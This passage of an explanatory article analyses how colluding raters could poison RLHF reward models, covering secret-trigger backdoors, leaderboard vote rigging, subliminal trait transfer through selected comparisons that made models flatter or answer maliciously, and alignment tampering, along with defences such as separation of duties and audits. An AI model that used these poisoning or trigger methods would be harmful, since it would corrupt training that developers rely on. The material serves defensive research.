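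This could be particularly useful against a secret trigger, which works in a single reward model because no honest label contradicts it. At least 15 of the 20 models would have no examples of the trigger in their training data and would probably score the answer normally. However, each model would be trained on only a twentieth of the data, or about 8,100 comparisons in Anthropic's case. The developer would also have to put the models' scores on a common scale.

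How the developer combines the models matters as much as the split. MaxMin-RLHF protects minorities by maximising the satisfaction of the least satisfied raters. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that it isn't strategyproof, so raters can sometimes gain by misreporting what they want.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what a trained model can reveal about any record in its data, and that also limits how much the record can influence the model. For any two data sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set of outcomes $S$, training $M$ must satisfy

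$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the privacy budget, not a share of false data, and a smaller budget means stronger privacy. The small number $\delta$ allows for rare exceptions. The usual training method caps the length of each example's gradient, then adds random noise to the total.

In *Crowding Out The Noise*, Solanki, Bhange and colleagues tested how differential privacy affects groups that plant a signal in training data, as in Hardt and colleagues' résumé experiment. They trained classifiers on résumés, handwritten digits, photographs and bank records, with privacy budgets from 1 to 15. On all four data sets, a group needed a larger share of the data for near-perfect success when privacy was stronger.

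Solanki and colleagues also derived a formula for the minimum success a group is guaranteed, which falls as the noise increases. The formula doesn't limit how much more the group might achieve, so the experiments are better evidence of protection. Stronger privacy also made the classifiers less accurate. The researchers conclude that a company can't rely on privacy to block a large group without making its own model uncompetitive. They consider the group's loss of influence a drawback, because workers and users may have good reasons to organise.

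These results may not carry over to raters. The researchers didn't test reward models, and their guarantee limits the influence of a single record, whereas a rater supplies hundreds or thousands. Ignoring $\delta$, a privacy budget of 1 means that one record can multiply the probability of an outcome by at most 2.7. For five records the limit is 148, and for 500 it is too large to be useful. To limit a rater's influence, the developer would have to treat all of that rater's labels as one record, which requires much more noise or many more raters.

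Another approach, called local differential privacy, hides raters' opinions by randomly flipping some labels before the developer sees them. With a privacy budget of 1, each label has a 73% chance of staying the same. The flipping weakens honest and colluding raters equally, so it doesn't favour the honest ones. If honest raters lead colluders by 60 labels to 40, the expected lead shrinks from 20 labels to about 9, and chance can more easily reverse it.

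Labels might also be randomly flipped on the rater's own device, where a colluder could bypass the flipping and submit false labels without the noise that would weaken their effect. *SquareχPO* (2025) and *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (2025) therefore analyse false labels that enter before the flipping separately from those that enter after it.

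## Vetting, task assignment and separation of duties

A developer can also make collusion harder before anyone submits a label, by controlling who joins a project, who sees which comparison and who can change the result. Banks, government agencies and nuclear plants have dealt with dishonest insiders for decades, and much of what they do also applies to ratings.

Three guides set out that practice. The *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021) gives 22 recommendations based on more than 3,000 incidents that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University have collected since 2001. The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024) explains 26 minimum standards for US government bodies that handle classified information, and also covers contractors. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Preventive and Protective Measures against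 Insider Threats* (2020) covers nuclear sites and recommends a graded approach, in which protection rises with the harm a person could do. That approach suits rating projects, where an ordinary rater controls far less than the person who assigns the tasks.

### Screening, access and departure

The IAEA recommends three checks before someone starts work: confirm their identity, verify their qualifications and work history, and assess whether they are trustworthy. For raters, the identity check is probably the most valuable, because it makes Sybil accounts harder to create. A vendor would have to repeat it periodically, since a verified rater can hand the account to someone else. Checking qualifications matters most on specialist subjects, where a few impostors could supply a large share of the labels.

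The trustworthiness assessment is harder to justify. The IAEA suggests looking for debts, grudges, worrying ideologies, addictions and psychiatric conditions, and lists financial and medical records among the possible sources. A quarter of the American data workers in the survey described earlier relied on public assistance, so a vendor that treated money trouble as a warning sign would turn away many honest people. Screening for political views would also skew the opinions the reward model learns. The IAEA notes that national laws might restrict such checks.

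Even thorough checks miss some people. Bunn and Sagan (2014), in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, note that the American spy Aldrich Ames passed lie detector tests. Leonid Smirnov, who stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a Russian plant in 1992, had been a trusted employee there for many years. The IAEA therefore recommends repeating the checks during employment. For raters, reviewing a sample of their recent labels would be cheaper and less intrusive than repeating the checks.

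Under the principle of least privilege, people get access only to what their job requires. A rater needs the instructions, the prompt and the two answers, but not the client's name, who else has the same comparison or how those people labelled it. Withholding the other details makes it harder for a group to choose a target and for an organiser to check that the raters they bribed labelled as agreed. Gardner and colleagues warn that people who change jobs often keep their old access. A rater who becomes a reviewer should lose the right to label on the same project, or they could approve their own work.

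The IAEA advises cancelling people's access when they leave. Closing a rating account is simple, but the rater's labels stay in the data. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of computer sabotage in which 92% of the attacks followed a bad event at work, such as a dismissal, a demotion or a dispute. If aggrieved raters behave similarly, a developer should check most closely the labels submitted just after a pay cut or a notice of dismissal. The study covered only people who had committed sabotage, so it doesn't show how many others went through similar events without doing so.

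### Different people for different jobs

Separation of duties means dividing a process among several people so that nobody can commit fraud or sabotage alone. Gardner and colleagues think that people are less likely to try if they first have to recruit a colleague. A colluding group has already recruited its members, so the protection depends on how many of the separate jobs they can fill. The table shows one way to divide a rating project.

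| Job | What the person controls | Limits on the job |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt writer | Subject and wording, including any trigger | Doesn't label comparisons or know who will |
| Rater | The label | Doesn't write prompts, choose tasks or see other people's labels |
| Task assigner | Which rater gets which comparison | Sets general rules for a program, but can't route single comparisons |
| Auditor | Which labels count as wrong | Relabels a random sample without seeing the first label or the rater's name |

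Separating prompt writers from raters would be the most effective defense against secret triggers like the one Rando and Tramèr tested. Suppose colluders make up 5% of the people on a project with 42,500 comparisons, about the size of their data set. If everyone labels their own prompts, the colluders can put a trigger into 2,125 comparisons and label all of them falsely. If a program sends each prompt to a random rater instead, the colluders will label only about 106 of those comparisons, and honest raters will label the other 2,019.

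The reward model then learns from 19 honest labels for every false one on prompts with the trigger, rather than from the group's labels alone. Nobody seems to have tested this arrangement, but under Hardt and colleagues' theory of collective action, the group is no longer guaranteed to succeed at that ratio unless honest raters are almost evenly split.

The calculation fails if the group includes a task assigner who can send all 2,125 prompts back to its members. That job therefore needs stricter vetting than a rater's. Letting a program route the prompts, and requiring two people to approve any change to it, would be safer still. Gardner and colleagues warn that staff can easily get round a separation of duties that exists only in a written policy, so the software should enforce the separation.

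Auditors also need oversight. Bunn and Sagan report that guards committed 41% of the insider thefts in one database of guarded, non-nuclear sites, and Gardner and colleagues advise organisations to design audits so that auditors can't collude. A developer could hire auditors through a different vendor and have a program choose both the sample and the auditor. The list of suspected accounts also needs protection. Robert Hanssen, who spied for Russia while working at the FBI, searched the bureau's database for his own name to see whether anyone was investigating him.

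Separation of duties can fail even when it is well designed. In a case described by Gardner and colleagues, a clerk at a motor vehicle department and three accomplices sold more than 1,000 fraudulent driving licences over five years. One insider took the money in the car park, and another processed the application indoors. Bunn and Sagan describe a bank in Northern Ireland where two managers had to open the vault together. In 2004 thieves kidnapped both managers' families and left with £26 million. Conspiracies made up about 10% of the crimes in one database, but none of the nuclear security experts that Bunn and a colleague surveyed rated a group of insiders as a highly credible threat.

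Small organisations may not have enough staff to separate every job. A team of 40 raters could still use a weaker form of separation, in which everyone both writes prompts and rates but nobody labels their own prompts.

### A record of every label

Separation of duties works only if nobody can quietly change the labels afterwards. NSA, CISA, FBI and partner agencies (2025) recommend a signed database that allows new entries but no changes to old ones. Whoever revises an item signs the revision, and the old version stays on record. The agencies explicitly include RLHF data. They also advise developers to check the database's certificate before each training run, and to stop the run and audit the data if the check fails.

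Signing labels protects honest ones from tampering, but a colluder can still put a valid signature on a false label. Provenance records become useful once a developer has a suspect. If each entry also lists who wrote the prompt, who assigned it and who reviewed the label, the developer can find everything the suspect touched, ask other people to relabel it and retrain without it. Without such records, the developer might have to discard the whole batch to be safe.

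### Random assignment

Random assignment stops colluding raters from concentrating on their target. Suppose five of a project's 100 raters collude, and 1,000 of its 100,000 comparisons mention a certain company. If a program assigns the comparisons at random, the five will label about 50 of those 1,000. If raters choose their own tasks, the five could label all 1,000 by doing 200 each, which is a fifth of an average rater's workload.

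The right to skip unclear tasks, which OpenAI gave its raters in 2022, can undo this protection. A rater who skips everything except comparisons about the company has in effect chosen their own tasks. They would skip 99 comparisons for each one they label, so a developer who counts skips would notice. A rater who skips less often gets fewer chances to influence the target.

Random assignment doesn't help when almost every comparison bears on the colluding group's goal, such as making the reward model favor longer answers. It also can't spread work across many raters when only a few are qualified to judge the subject.

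### What redundancy buys

Many organisations require two people to approve an important action. The closest equivalent in rating is to have several people, usually three, rate the same item and take the majority vote. Whether this protects against colluders depends on how much honest raters agree.

Let $q$ be the chance that an honest rater picks the answer the colluders want, and $a$ the colluders' share of the labels. Assume that colluders always pick their answer and that a program assigns the work at random. With one label per comparison, the share of labels in the group's favour is

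$$x=q+a(1-q),$$

so the group adds $a(1-q)$. With three raters, its answer wins if at least two of them pick it, which happens with probability

$$m(x)=3x^2-2x^3.$$

The group then raises the share of bad labels by $m(x)-m(q)$. Suppose the group supplies 5% of the labels. On a blatant comparison, where only 2% of honest raters would pick the colluders' answer, the group adds 4.9 percentage points of bad labels without majority voting and 1.2 points with it. On a contested comparison, where 30% of honest raters would pick that answer, majority voting increases the group's effect from 3.5 points to 4.5.

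The reason is that one colluder among three raters can decide the vote only if the other two disagree. Two honest raters disagree on 4% of the blatant comparisons but on 42% of the contested ones. Using three raters also gives the group more opportunities, because it has at least one member on 14% of the comparisons instead of 5%. Many of those extra opportunities succeed on contested comparisons, but almost none do on blatant ones. For a group of this size, majority voting starts to backfire when $q$ reaches about 19%.

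The next table adds three other arrangements. In each of them, the group still supplies 5% of all labels.

| Arrangement | Added bad labels, blatant (points) | Added bad labels, contested (points) |
|---|---|---|
| One label | 4.9 | 3.5 |
| Majority of three, assigned at random | 1.2 | 4.5 |
| Majority of three, colluders never on the same comparison | 0.6 | 4.4 |
| Two raters must agree, or the developer drops the comparison | 0.5 | 4.7 |
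| Majority of three, colluders choose tasks and work in pairs | 7.5 | 5.9 |

Redundancy without random assignment is worse than no redundancy. Two colluders on the same comparison can always outvote the third rater, so a group that can choose its tasks decides 7.5% of the comparisons with 5% of the labels. Keeping likely associates apart, such as people who joined through the same referral, halves the remaining damage on blatant comparisons but makes little difference on contested ones. Requiring two raters to agree has a similar effect but would also discard about 45% of the contested comparisons.

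With three labels per comparison, the developer pays for 30,000 labels instead of 10,000 to cover 10,000 comparisons, and the group has to supply 1,500 labels instead of 500 to keep its 5% share. If the group can supply only 500, its share falls to 1.7%, and it adds 0.3 points on blatant comparisons and 1.5 on contested ones. The developer could instead spend the same money on 30,000 different comparisons with one label each. The group would then add 1.6 points on blatant comparisons and 1.2 on contested ones, so labeling more comparisons would protect contested subjects slightly better than collecting more votes on each one.

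A developer can train on all three labels instead of reducing them to one, which leaves the group's effect on contested comparisons at 3.5 points and means the reward model can learn that people disagree. Using the majority label only where raters nearly always agree would combine the better result from each column. The overlapping labels would also supply the data that most methods for detecting collusion need.

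### Gold items and outside experts

Gold items test raters against answers the developer already knows. They work well for catching raters who click at random, but a colluding rater answers honestly on most subjects. Suppose 2% of a rater's 2,000 comparisons are gold items, and 5% of those concern the company the group wants to promote. The rater sees 40 gold items, and only two bear on the group's goal. A colluding rater who fails those two and passes the rest scores 95%, which may be higher than an honest but tired rater's score.

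The developer can write more gold items on subjects that an attacker would probably choose. However, a gold item needs an answer that almost everyone accepts, so it can only test raters on comparisons with an obvious answer, where majority voting already works. Gold items don't cover contested comparisons, where colluders have the most influence.

Dong, Li and Wang (2021), in *Incentivizing an Unknown Crowd*, point out that if all the raters collude, nobody can reliably detect it without some true labels. They suggest getting these from a trusted expert, who costs more than an ordinary rater, so the developer can't use one for everything. In their system, a program learns when to pay for the expert and how much to pay the raters. It learns mainly from sudden changes in the raters' apparent accuracy, which collusion often causes.

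The researchers report that the system coped with frequent collusion in tests on four data sets. Their colluders were trying to earn more for less effort. A group that falsifies one label in 20 from its first day wouldn't cause a sudden change, and the expert's label on a contested comparison would be one more opinion.

### Paying raters to agree

Where no right answer exists, a developer can pay raters a bonus for agreeing with a colleague. In the simplest version, everyone can collect the full bonus by always choosing the answer shown first. Liu and Chen (2017), in *Sequential Peer Prediction*, use a version that removes this loophole. A program picks another rater of the same comparison at random and pays

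$$\text{bonus}=B\,\Big[\mathbf{1}(\text{labels agree})-p_ip_j-(1-p_i)(1-p_j)\Big].$$

Here $B$ sets the size of the bonus, and $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the two labels agree and 0 if not. The shares $p_i$ and $p_j$ are how often each rater chose the first answer on other comparisons, so the last two terms estimate how often the two would agree by chance. If both raters always choose the first answer, their actual and expected rates of agreement are both 1, so the bonus is 0.

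Suppose that raters are right 80% of the time and choose the first answer half the time. Two honest raters agree on 68% of comparisons, so the average bonus is 0.18 when $B$ is 1. But the bonus rewards agreement whether or not the labels are honest. As Liu and Chen acknowledge, if all the raters reversed every label, they would still agree on 68% of comparisons and earn the same bonus.

A small group of colluders would lose money under this scheme. If they always choose the worse answer on some comparisons, they agree with one another every time but with an honest rater only 20% of the time. When they are 5% of the raters, a false label earns them −0.26 on average, while an honest label would earn 0.16. Joining the group is profitable only if it includes more than about 38% of the people who rate that subject. Five colluders among nine medical specialists would be well above that share, and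 the other four would then earn more by giving false labels too.

The penalty also depends on raters wanting to earn as much as possible. At a bonus scale of one dollar, 500 false labels would cost a colluder about $210, which an outside organiser could easily refund. Dong and colleagues likewise say that payment has a limited effect on people who want to do damage. A peer-agreement bonus would also cost honest raters money whenever they hold an unusual opinion, and would teach them to guess the majority view.

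Adding raters can make collusion a worse problem. *A Misreport- and Collusion-Proof Crowdsourcing Mechanism without Quality Verification* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2020) designs payments that make it unprofitable for skilled workers to pass tasks to unskilled ones. In the paper's model, each additional worker creates more chances to collude, so preventing collusion can cost the employer more than the extra work is worth.

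### Votes on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks language models, shows how several of these measures perform together. A visitor enters a prompt, gets answers from two randomly chosen, unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site calculates each model's score with the Bradley-Terry formula, which developers also use to fit reward models. The votes set a ranking and don't train a model, but a company could gain a lot by manipulating them.

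In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang and colleagues (2025) simulated attacks on a voting-based leaderboard using a copy of its past votes. Hiding the models' names gave limited protection, because an attacker could identify which model had written an answer with over 95% accuracy. Moving a model from second place to first took 696 votes, and moving one from fifth to first took 3,127.

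Random pairing made this much more work. The favoured model appeared in only about one pairing in 65, so the simulated manipulator had to request 45,000 pairs of answers to cast the 696 useful votes. The site can count those requests, just as a developer can count a rater's skips.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) identified a weakness in this protection. The formula estimates all the scores together, so a vote between two other models also shifts the favoured model's rank. In simulations, manipulators who used every vote could improve a model's rank with only hundreds of votes. With 20,000 votes, the model rose about ten places on average, compared with four when they used only the pairings that included it. It still rose five or six places when it never appeared in their pairings. Adding 100,000 honest votes reduced the gain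 by only about one place.

Random assignment keeps colluding raters away from most comparisons about their target. Their labels on other subjects may still affect how the reward model scores that target, because comparisons on different subjects share the same features. Nobody has measured how large this effect would be for raters.

Huang and colleagues worked with the site's developers on safeguards, and give the cost of an attack with $N$ requests or votes as

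$$\left\lceil\frac{N}{m}\right\rceil c_{\text{account}}+N\,c_{\text{action}}+c_{\text{detector}},$$

where $m$ is the number of actions each account may take, and the last term is the cost of learning to recognise the models. With no safeguards, only that last term matters, and the researchers put it at $440. A limit of 100 actions per account would force someone who needs 45,000 requests to obtain 450 accounts. Rejecting repeated prompts would cost the manipulator about $2.20 per action, or $99,000 for the same attack.

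The site already had rate limits, bot protection and a system for detecting malicious users. Its developers have since worked on adding logins and another test that visitors are human. They told the researchers that they knew of no real attempt to manipulate the ranking. Each safeguard has a side effect, though. Requiring a login may change how people vote or keep them away. Adding noise to the published ranking makes manipulators easier to identify but makes the ranking less accurate for everyone else.

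Min and colleagues tested some defences. Suspending users who repeatedly abstained or cast the same vote removed 80% of the gain from the simplest attack. Systems for detecting unusual voting patterns caught far fewer manipulators when those manipulators also cast ordinary votes. Discarding votes that contradicted the models' past results helped only a little, and the favoured model still gained six or seven places under the strictest filter, compared with nine or ten under the mildest. Such filtering would also discard honest votes from people who noticed that a weak model had improved.

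Safeguards such as account verification and rate limits would transfer most easily to the ratings that chatbot users give under an answer. They would help less with hired raters, because hired raters already have verified accounts and a rate limit can't stop a colluding group whose members each do a normal day's work.

### Monitoring and reporting

Insider-threat programmes also record what normal work looks like so that managers can notice departures from it. The IAEA recommends written procedures because they make it easier for colleagues to see when someone deviates. For ratings, a useful baseline would include the share of tasks each person skips, how their agreement with others varies by subject, and how much of each subject they label. A baseline would not expose a group that has colluded since the project began, because it would already include the group's behaviour.

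Too many alarms can be as bad as too few. In 2012 three protesters broke into Y-12, an American site that stores enriched uranium. Bunn and Sagan explain that a new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the guards had apparently grown tired of checking them. A reviewer who has to investigate 70 honest raters to find five colluders may well grow tired of checking too.

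AI could review far more records than people can. Baweja, Barr and Murphy (2025), in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence for Insider Threat Mitigation*, see that as its main attraction for nuclear sites. They also warn that there is little data on real insiders for such systems to learn from, and that the systems raise privacy and fairness concerns, can be misused and give attackers a new target.

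Colleagues may notice what software misses, but they often do not report it. In the study of computer sabotage that Bunn and Sagan cite, 97% of the insiders had worried a supervisor or co-worker beforehand, and their organisations had ignored the signs. Sharif Mobley, whom Yemen later arrested over alleged links to al-Qaeda, worked at five American nuclear plants and talked to co-workers about holy war. None of them seems to have reported this, although the rules required them to.

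A rater who is offered a bribe needs a safe way to report it. Raters may fear losing the job or breaching a confidentiality agreement, and many don't know any manager. The developer could offer a contact outside the vendor, promise that a report won't affect the rater's work and exempt such reports from the agreement. The National Insider Threat Task Force wants officials responsible for privacy, civil liberties and whistleblowers to help design an insider threat programme from the start. It would be sensible for vendors to do the same, because raters who distrust the people watching them are unlikely to confide in them.

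### What the measures cost

Redundancy is the most expensive measure. If raters earn $15 an hour and label 20 comparisons in that time, triple labelling a data set the size of Anthropic's in 2022 would cost an extra $243,000 in wages. With specialists at $300 an hour, it would cost almost $5 million. Triple labelling a random tenth of the data would cost a tenth as much and still let the developer look for collusion and find out which subjects are contested. Random assignment and separate roles cost much less. However, random assignment gives raters less choice over their work and may send them subjects they know little about.

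Screening and surveillance also reduce privacy, mostly for honest people, and may even increase the risk by making people disgruntled. Bunn and Sagan say that disgruntled employees are much more likely to become insider threats and less likely to report anything odd. They recommend complaints procedures that lead to action, recognition for good work and an end to bullying by managers, none of which is very expensive. The IAEA includes good working conditions among its preventive measures, and Gardner and colleagues report that insider misbehaviour is less common where employees feel supported. This correlation doesn't prove that better treatment would prevent sabotage. But paying raters for the hours they spend waiting would be worthwhile even if it had no effect on security, and it is hard to say the same of software that times them to the second.

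### Evidence that such programmes work

There is little evidence that insider-threat programmes prevent harm. Gardner and colleagues' collection contains only cases in which a court convicted the insider or found them liable. It shows how those insiders behaved, but not how many attacks the recommended measures prevented or how many went unnoticed. Bunn and Sagan chose their cases because something had gone wrong. The US task force has assessed more than 97 government bodies, but it checks whether they meet the standards, not whether they have fewer incidents.

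Nuclear organisations have the longest experience of vetting. The Nautilus Institute's *NC3 Insider Threats*, which covers nuclear weapons command and control, notes that programmes to ensure that staff are reliable have existed since the Cold War. It calls them "imperfect solutions" because people with security clearances have still committed theft, espionage and mass shootings. Nobody knows how many such crimes the programmes have prevented.

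No published trial seems to compare rating projects with and without these measures. The Chatbot Arena simulations are the closest evidence, and their defences made manipulation harder but didn't stop it. The case for random assignment and for separating prompt writers from raters rests mainly on arithmetic. A developer could test these measures cheaply by asking a few trusted raters to collude on a practice project and measuring how much of their plan succeeds. Bunn and Sagan recommend similar exercises for nuclear sites.

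## Inspecting the data and the trained model

After collecting the labels, a developer can still look for signs of manipulation in the data and in the model trained on it. Reading the comparisons one at a time is slow, so researchers have built tools that describe in words what raters preferred across a whole data set.

### Putting preferences into words

Movva, Milli and colleagues (*What's In My Human Feedback?*, 2026) convert both answers in each comparison into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and subtract one from the other. They train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that breaks such lists down into a few recurring patterns, on these differences. It learns 32 patterns, of which about four apply to a typical comparison. A language model reads five comparisons where a pattern is strong and describes the pattern, for example as refusing the user's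 request. The researchers keep a description only if a second language model can use it to recognise the pattern in other comparisons. They then estimate how much each pattern changes an answer's chance of winning, with length held constant.

On seven data sets, these patterns achieved on average about two thirds of a reward model's improvement over guessing. In the Chatbot Arena votes, the largest effect came from refusals, which lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. Many of the losing answers had correctly refused a toxic request. Anthropic's raters showed the opposite preference, and going along with a violent or illegal request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 14 points. The Arena pattern could have arisen without collusion, since people who ask for something forbidden probably dislike being refused.

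Another result shows how easily a developer could misread such a list. In the Community Alignment data set, answers that stressed environmental sustainability lost 34 points. Movva and colleagues read the comparisons and concluded that sustainability had little to do with what the users had asked. A developer who saw only the list might have suspected an oil company, even though three quarters of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning.

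The same method can estimate a separate weight for each rater. In Community Alignment, raters differed most over layout. Most preferred lists, but about 18% preferred paragraphs. Movva and colleagues used these weights to personalise predictions. A developer could also use them to find raters who favour a certain company, then check whether those raters share a vendor, referral or start date.

The tool compares only the answers, so it would miss a trigger in the prompt. It could also miss a rare target, because it has just 32 patterns to cover a whole data set. The rarest pattern among the researchers' main examples occurs in 4% of comparisons.

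In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) begin by asking a language model why someone might choose each option. They condense its replies into 10 or 15 named qualities, such as conciseness, and find the direction in the embeddings that matches each quality. In two experiments, they used some of a person's choices to predict others. Predictions limited to these directions were 8.1 points more accurate for moral dilemmas and 6.8 points more accurate for films than predictions limited to the same number of random directions.

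Chatbot answers were harder to describe. Fifteen qualities covered only 6% of the variation between them, compared with about 15% for dilemmas and films. When people could confirm or remove the model's guesses about their taste in films, they preferred the resulting summaries, but the predictions didn't improve. A developer should therefore test any description, however convincing, on labels that the tool hasn't seen.

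An earlier tool, *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025), compressed preferences into a short list of written principles. Movva and colleagues report that their tool found over 1.5 times as many significant preferences, including Arena voters' tendency to vote against refusals, which the earlier tool missed.

### Traits that don't show in the text

All these tools work only if someone can name the difference. In subliminal learning, though, a model picks up a trait from data that seem unrelated to it. For example, a model told to love owls writes sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers starts to name owls as its favourite animal. Anthropic found that traits didn't transfer reliably when the two models had different base models. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o were an exception, probably because they came from the same checkpoint.

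Preference labels can carry such a trait too. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), a neutral copy of Qwen 2.5 7B wrote five number sequences for each prompt, and a second copy acted as the judge. The researchers measured how much more likely each sequence became when the judge was told to love a certain animal. They labelled the sequence with the biggest increase as preferred and the one with the smallest as rejected. After DPO on 30,000 such comparisons, the model's preference for the animal rose by 9.5 points for lions, 5.5 for cats and 0.3 for pandas, relative to a control. Swapping the labels lowered it by 3.7, 7.9 and 1.1 points respectively.

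*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) tested whether a judge's scores can transfer its preference to a model during reinforcement learning. Two small models wrote made-up words or numbers, and a judge that preferred one animal scored their output. The researchers established transfer in 17 of 46 valid set-ups. A typical effect changed the relative likelihood of two animals' names by only about 7%, and the models' actual answers hardly changed. The researchers detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family.

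Logit-linear selection, a method introduced by Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, changes neither answers nor labels. It selects which existing comparisons to train on. For an instruction $s$, such as "answer in Spanish", each comparison gets the score

$$w=\log\frac{p(y_w\mid x,s)}{p(y_l\mid x,s)}-\log\frac{p(y_w\mid x)}{p(y_l\mid x)},$$

where $p$ is the probability that a language model gives an answer. The score measures how much the instruction strengthens the model's preference for the winning answer. Most scores are close to zero, but training on the highest-scoring comparisons adds up thousands of small pushes in one direction. A model trained on a selection with no Spanish in it began to answer in Spanish.

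This effect does cross model families. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) used a one-billion-parameter model to select 25,000 comparisons from 740,000. DPO on this selection made all five models they tried more inclined to flatter users, and DPO on another selection made them more inclined to give malicious answers. Four of the five models were unrelated to the one that selected the data.

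Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) found in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model (a larger $\beta$) increased the transfer from selected comparisons, while a small $\beta$ prevented it. A weaker penalty strengthened the trigger attack on DPO described earlier, so no single setting protects against both.

### Could human raters do this?

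Human raters judge a chatbot's text, since they don't share a base model with it and can't read its probabilities. When Magistrali and colleagues had their judge work from text too, by reading two sequences and naming the one it preferred, its preference for an animal mostly failed to transfer through its labels. They compared a model trained on the judge's labels with one trained on the reversed labels. If the transfer had worked, the first model would have shown the stronger preference for the animal on well over half the questions, but it did so on none for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas. When they first fine-tuned the judge to love the animal, the result was 84% for lions but only 2% for cats.

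There is very little evidence from human raters. *Subliminal Preference Transfer in LLMs*, an informal account of a Stanford study, describes models trained on neutral conversations rated by people from four countries, with about 600 comparisons per country. The models didn't reliably move towards the opinions of their raters' country on other subjects. With so little data and a model of only 0.5 billion parameters, the study could easily have missed a weak effect.

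Raters who secretly let a chatbot choose for them would bring a model into the process, but the chatbot would still be judging text. Selecting which comparisons reach training is a more realistic risk, because it works across model families. Ordinary raters don't control this selection, but a vendor that filters its data before delivery does, and so does an engineer at the AI company. A developer can reduce this risk by asking vendors for every comparison they collected and doing the filtering itself.

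Hu and colleagues also offer a tool for finding such signals, SALVE, which searches for the instruction that would best explain the data. It first fits a block of numbers in place of a written instruction, then prompts the model to put that block into words and keeps the sentences that fit the data best. On number sequences from a model told to love an animal, SALVE named the animal in 18 of 20 runs.

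For most of the models, at least one of three runs on the selected comparisons produced text that revealed the trait. Runs on random comparisons produced almost no false alarms. One recovered text was an instruction to be a malevolent AI. Another, from data selected for flattery, was only a recommendation of a playful tone. The researchers graded the results knowing which trait to look for, which a developer wouldn't know.

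### What ordinary tests miss

A reward model with a backdoor can score as well as a clean one on ordinary prompts, so a normal test result is weak evidence that a model has no backdoor. If a trigger appears in one of every 100,000 ordinary prompts, a test with 10,000 random prompts has about a 10% chance of including it at least once, and one abnormal result would hardly change the average.

A developer who can't guess the trigger can still test how different raters' labels affect the reward model. In a leave-one-group-out audit, the developer retrains the model without the labels from one vendor or group and compares the new model with the original. If a preference for a certain company disappears, the removed labels caused it.

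The developer can estimate the effect before paying for any retraining. At the end of training, the gradients of all the comparisons cancel out. Removing a group $S$ upsets that balance, and the weights move to approximately

$$\theta_{-S}\approx\theta+H^{-1}\sum_{i\in S}g_i,$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of comparison $i$ and $H$ measures how sharply the remaining loss curves. In the earlier example, the flipped label left weights of 0.11 for warmth and 0.69 for advice. The formula predicts that removing it would change both to 0.40, as retraining without it did. Like the earlier results for linear models, the estimate is less reliable for a large network, so it is best used to decide which groups to test first.

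### An audit and its cost

A developer might have a data set of 162,000 comparisons, the size of Anthropic's in 2022, from ten equally large groups of raters. For each group, the developer trains one reward model without that group's labels and another without an equally large random sample of the other groups' labels. The second model shows how much changes just from having a tenth less data.

Chance differences between training runs can hide a real effect. According to *Measuring Subliminal Trait Transfer with Confusion Matrices*, fine-tuning on any data is likely to shift a model's answers to open-ended questions. In Kim and Choi's experiments, the shift that two runs had in common varied 1.4 to 8.5 times as much as the effect under study. They cancelled this shared shift by pairing runs that started from the same weights and used the same prompts, with at least eight pairs for each set-up,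 and the audit should do the same.

Eight pairs of training runs for each of ten groups make 160 runs. If the reward model has eight billion parameters and each answer, with its prompt, is 500 tokens long, training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, or $7\times10^{18}$ operations per run. A chip that does $4\times10^{14}$ useful operations a second would need just under five hours per run. At $3 an hour, the whole audit would take about 780 chip-hours and cost $2,300. A reward model 50 times as large would raise the cost to about $117,000, which is less than half the extra wages for triple labelling.

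The developer then gives every model the same pairs of answers, which are identical except that one answer in each pair praises the company. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) used 1,000 such pairs to test a reward model for a bias towards the word "AI". If leaving out one group lowers the preference for praise in all eight pairs of runs, chance is an unlikely explanation, because it would produce that result once in 256 times for a given group and about 4% of the time for at least one of ten.

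Adding the group's labels back in steps would strengthen the case. Hahm and colleagues did something similar when they trained reward models on data in which 0%, 3% or 5% of comparisons favoured their keyword. When they used each model to pick the best of several answers, the bias grew only at 5%.

The retrained model can also predict the labels it never saw, and comparing its predictions with those labels doesn't require guessing the group's goal. Suppose that, like Rando and Tramèr's clean model, it agrees with 73% of honest labels and therefore with 27% of reversed ones. If the group reversed 5% of its 16,200 labels, overall agreement would fall to 70.7%, a drop of more than six standard errors.

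The comparisons where the model and rater disagree may also reveal the trigger. If the group put a trigger in the prompts of its 810 reversed comparisons, it would appear in about 12% of those comparisons where the model and rater disagree, but in only 2% of those where they agree.

The audit can fail if the colluders work for several vendors. When the developer leaves out one vendor's labels, colluders at the others may still supply enough false labels to keep the backdoor working, so the model seems unchanged. Grouping raters by how they label or how they were recruited would help only if the developer finds a grouping that puts the colluders together.

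### Skewed ratings without colluders

An audit can show that a group's labels caused a bias, but not that the group intended it. Hahm and colleagues demonstrate that honest ratings can also bias a reward model if the model being trained writes its better answers in a biased way. They call this alignment tampering.

In one experiment, Qwen 2.5 7B was trained to give both good and poor answers to prompts containing the words "can you", and to mention "AI" only in the good ones. GPT-4.1 then ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts for helpfulness and harmlessness. Only the winner mentioned AI in 41% of the resulting comparisons, and only the loser did in 0.1%. In a survey of human raters, the figures were 36% and 1.3%.

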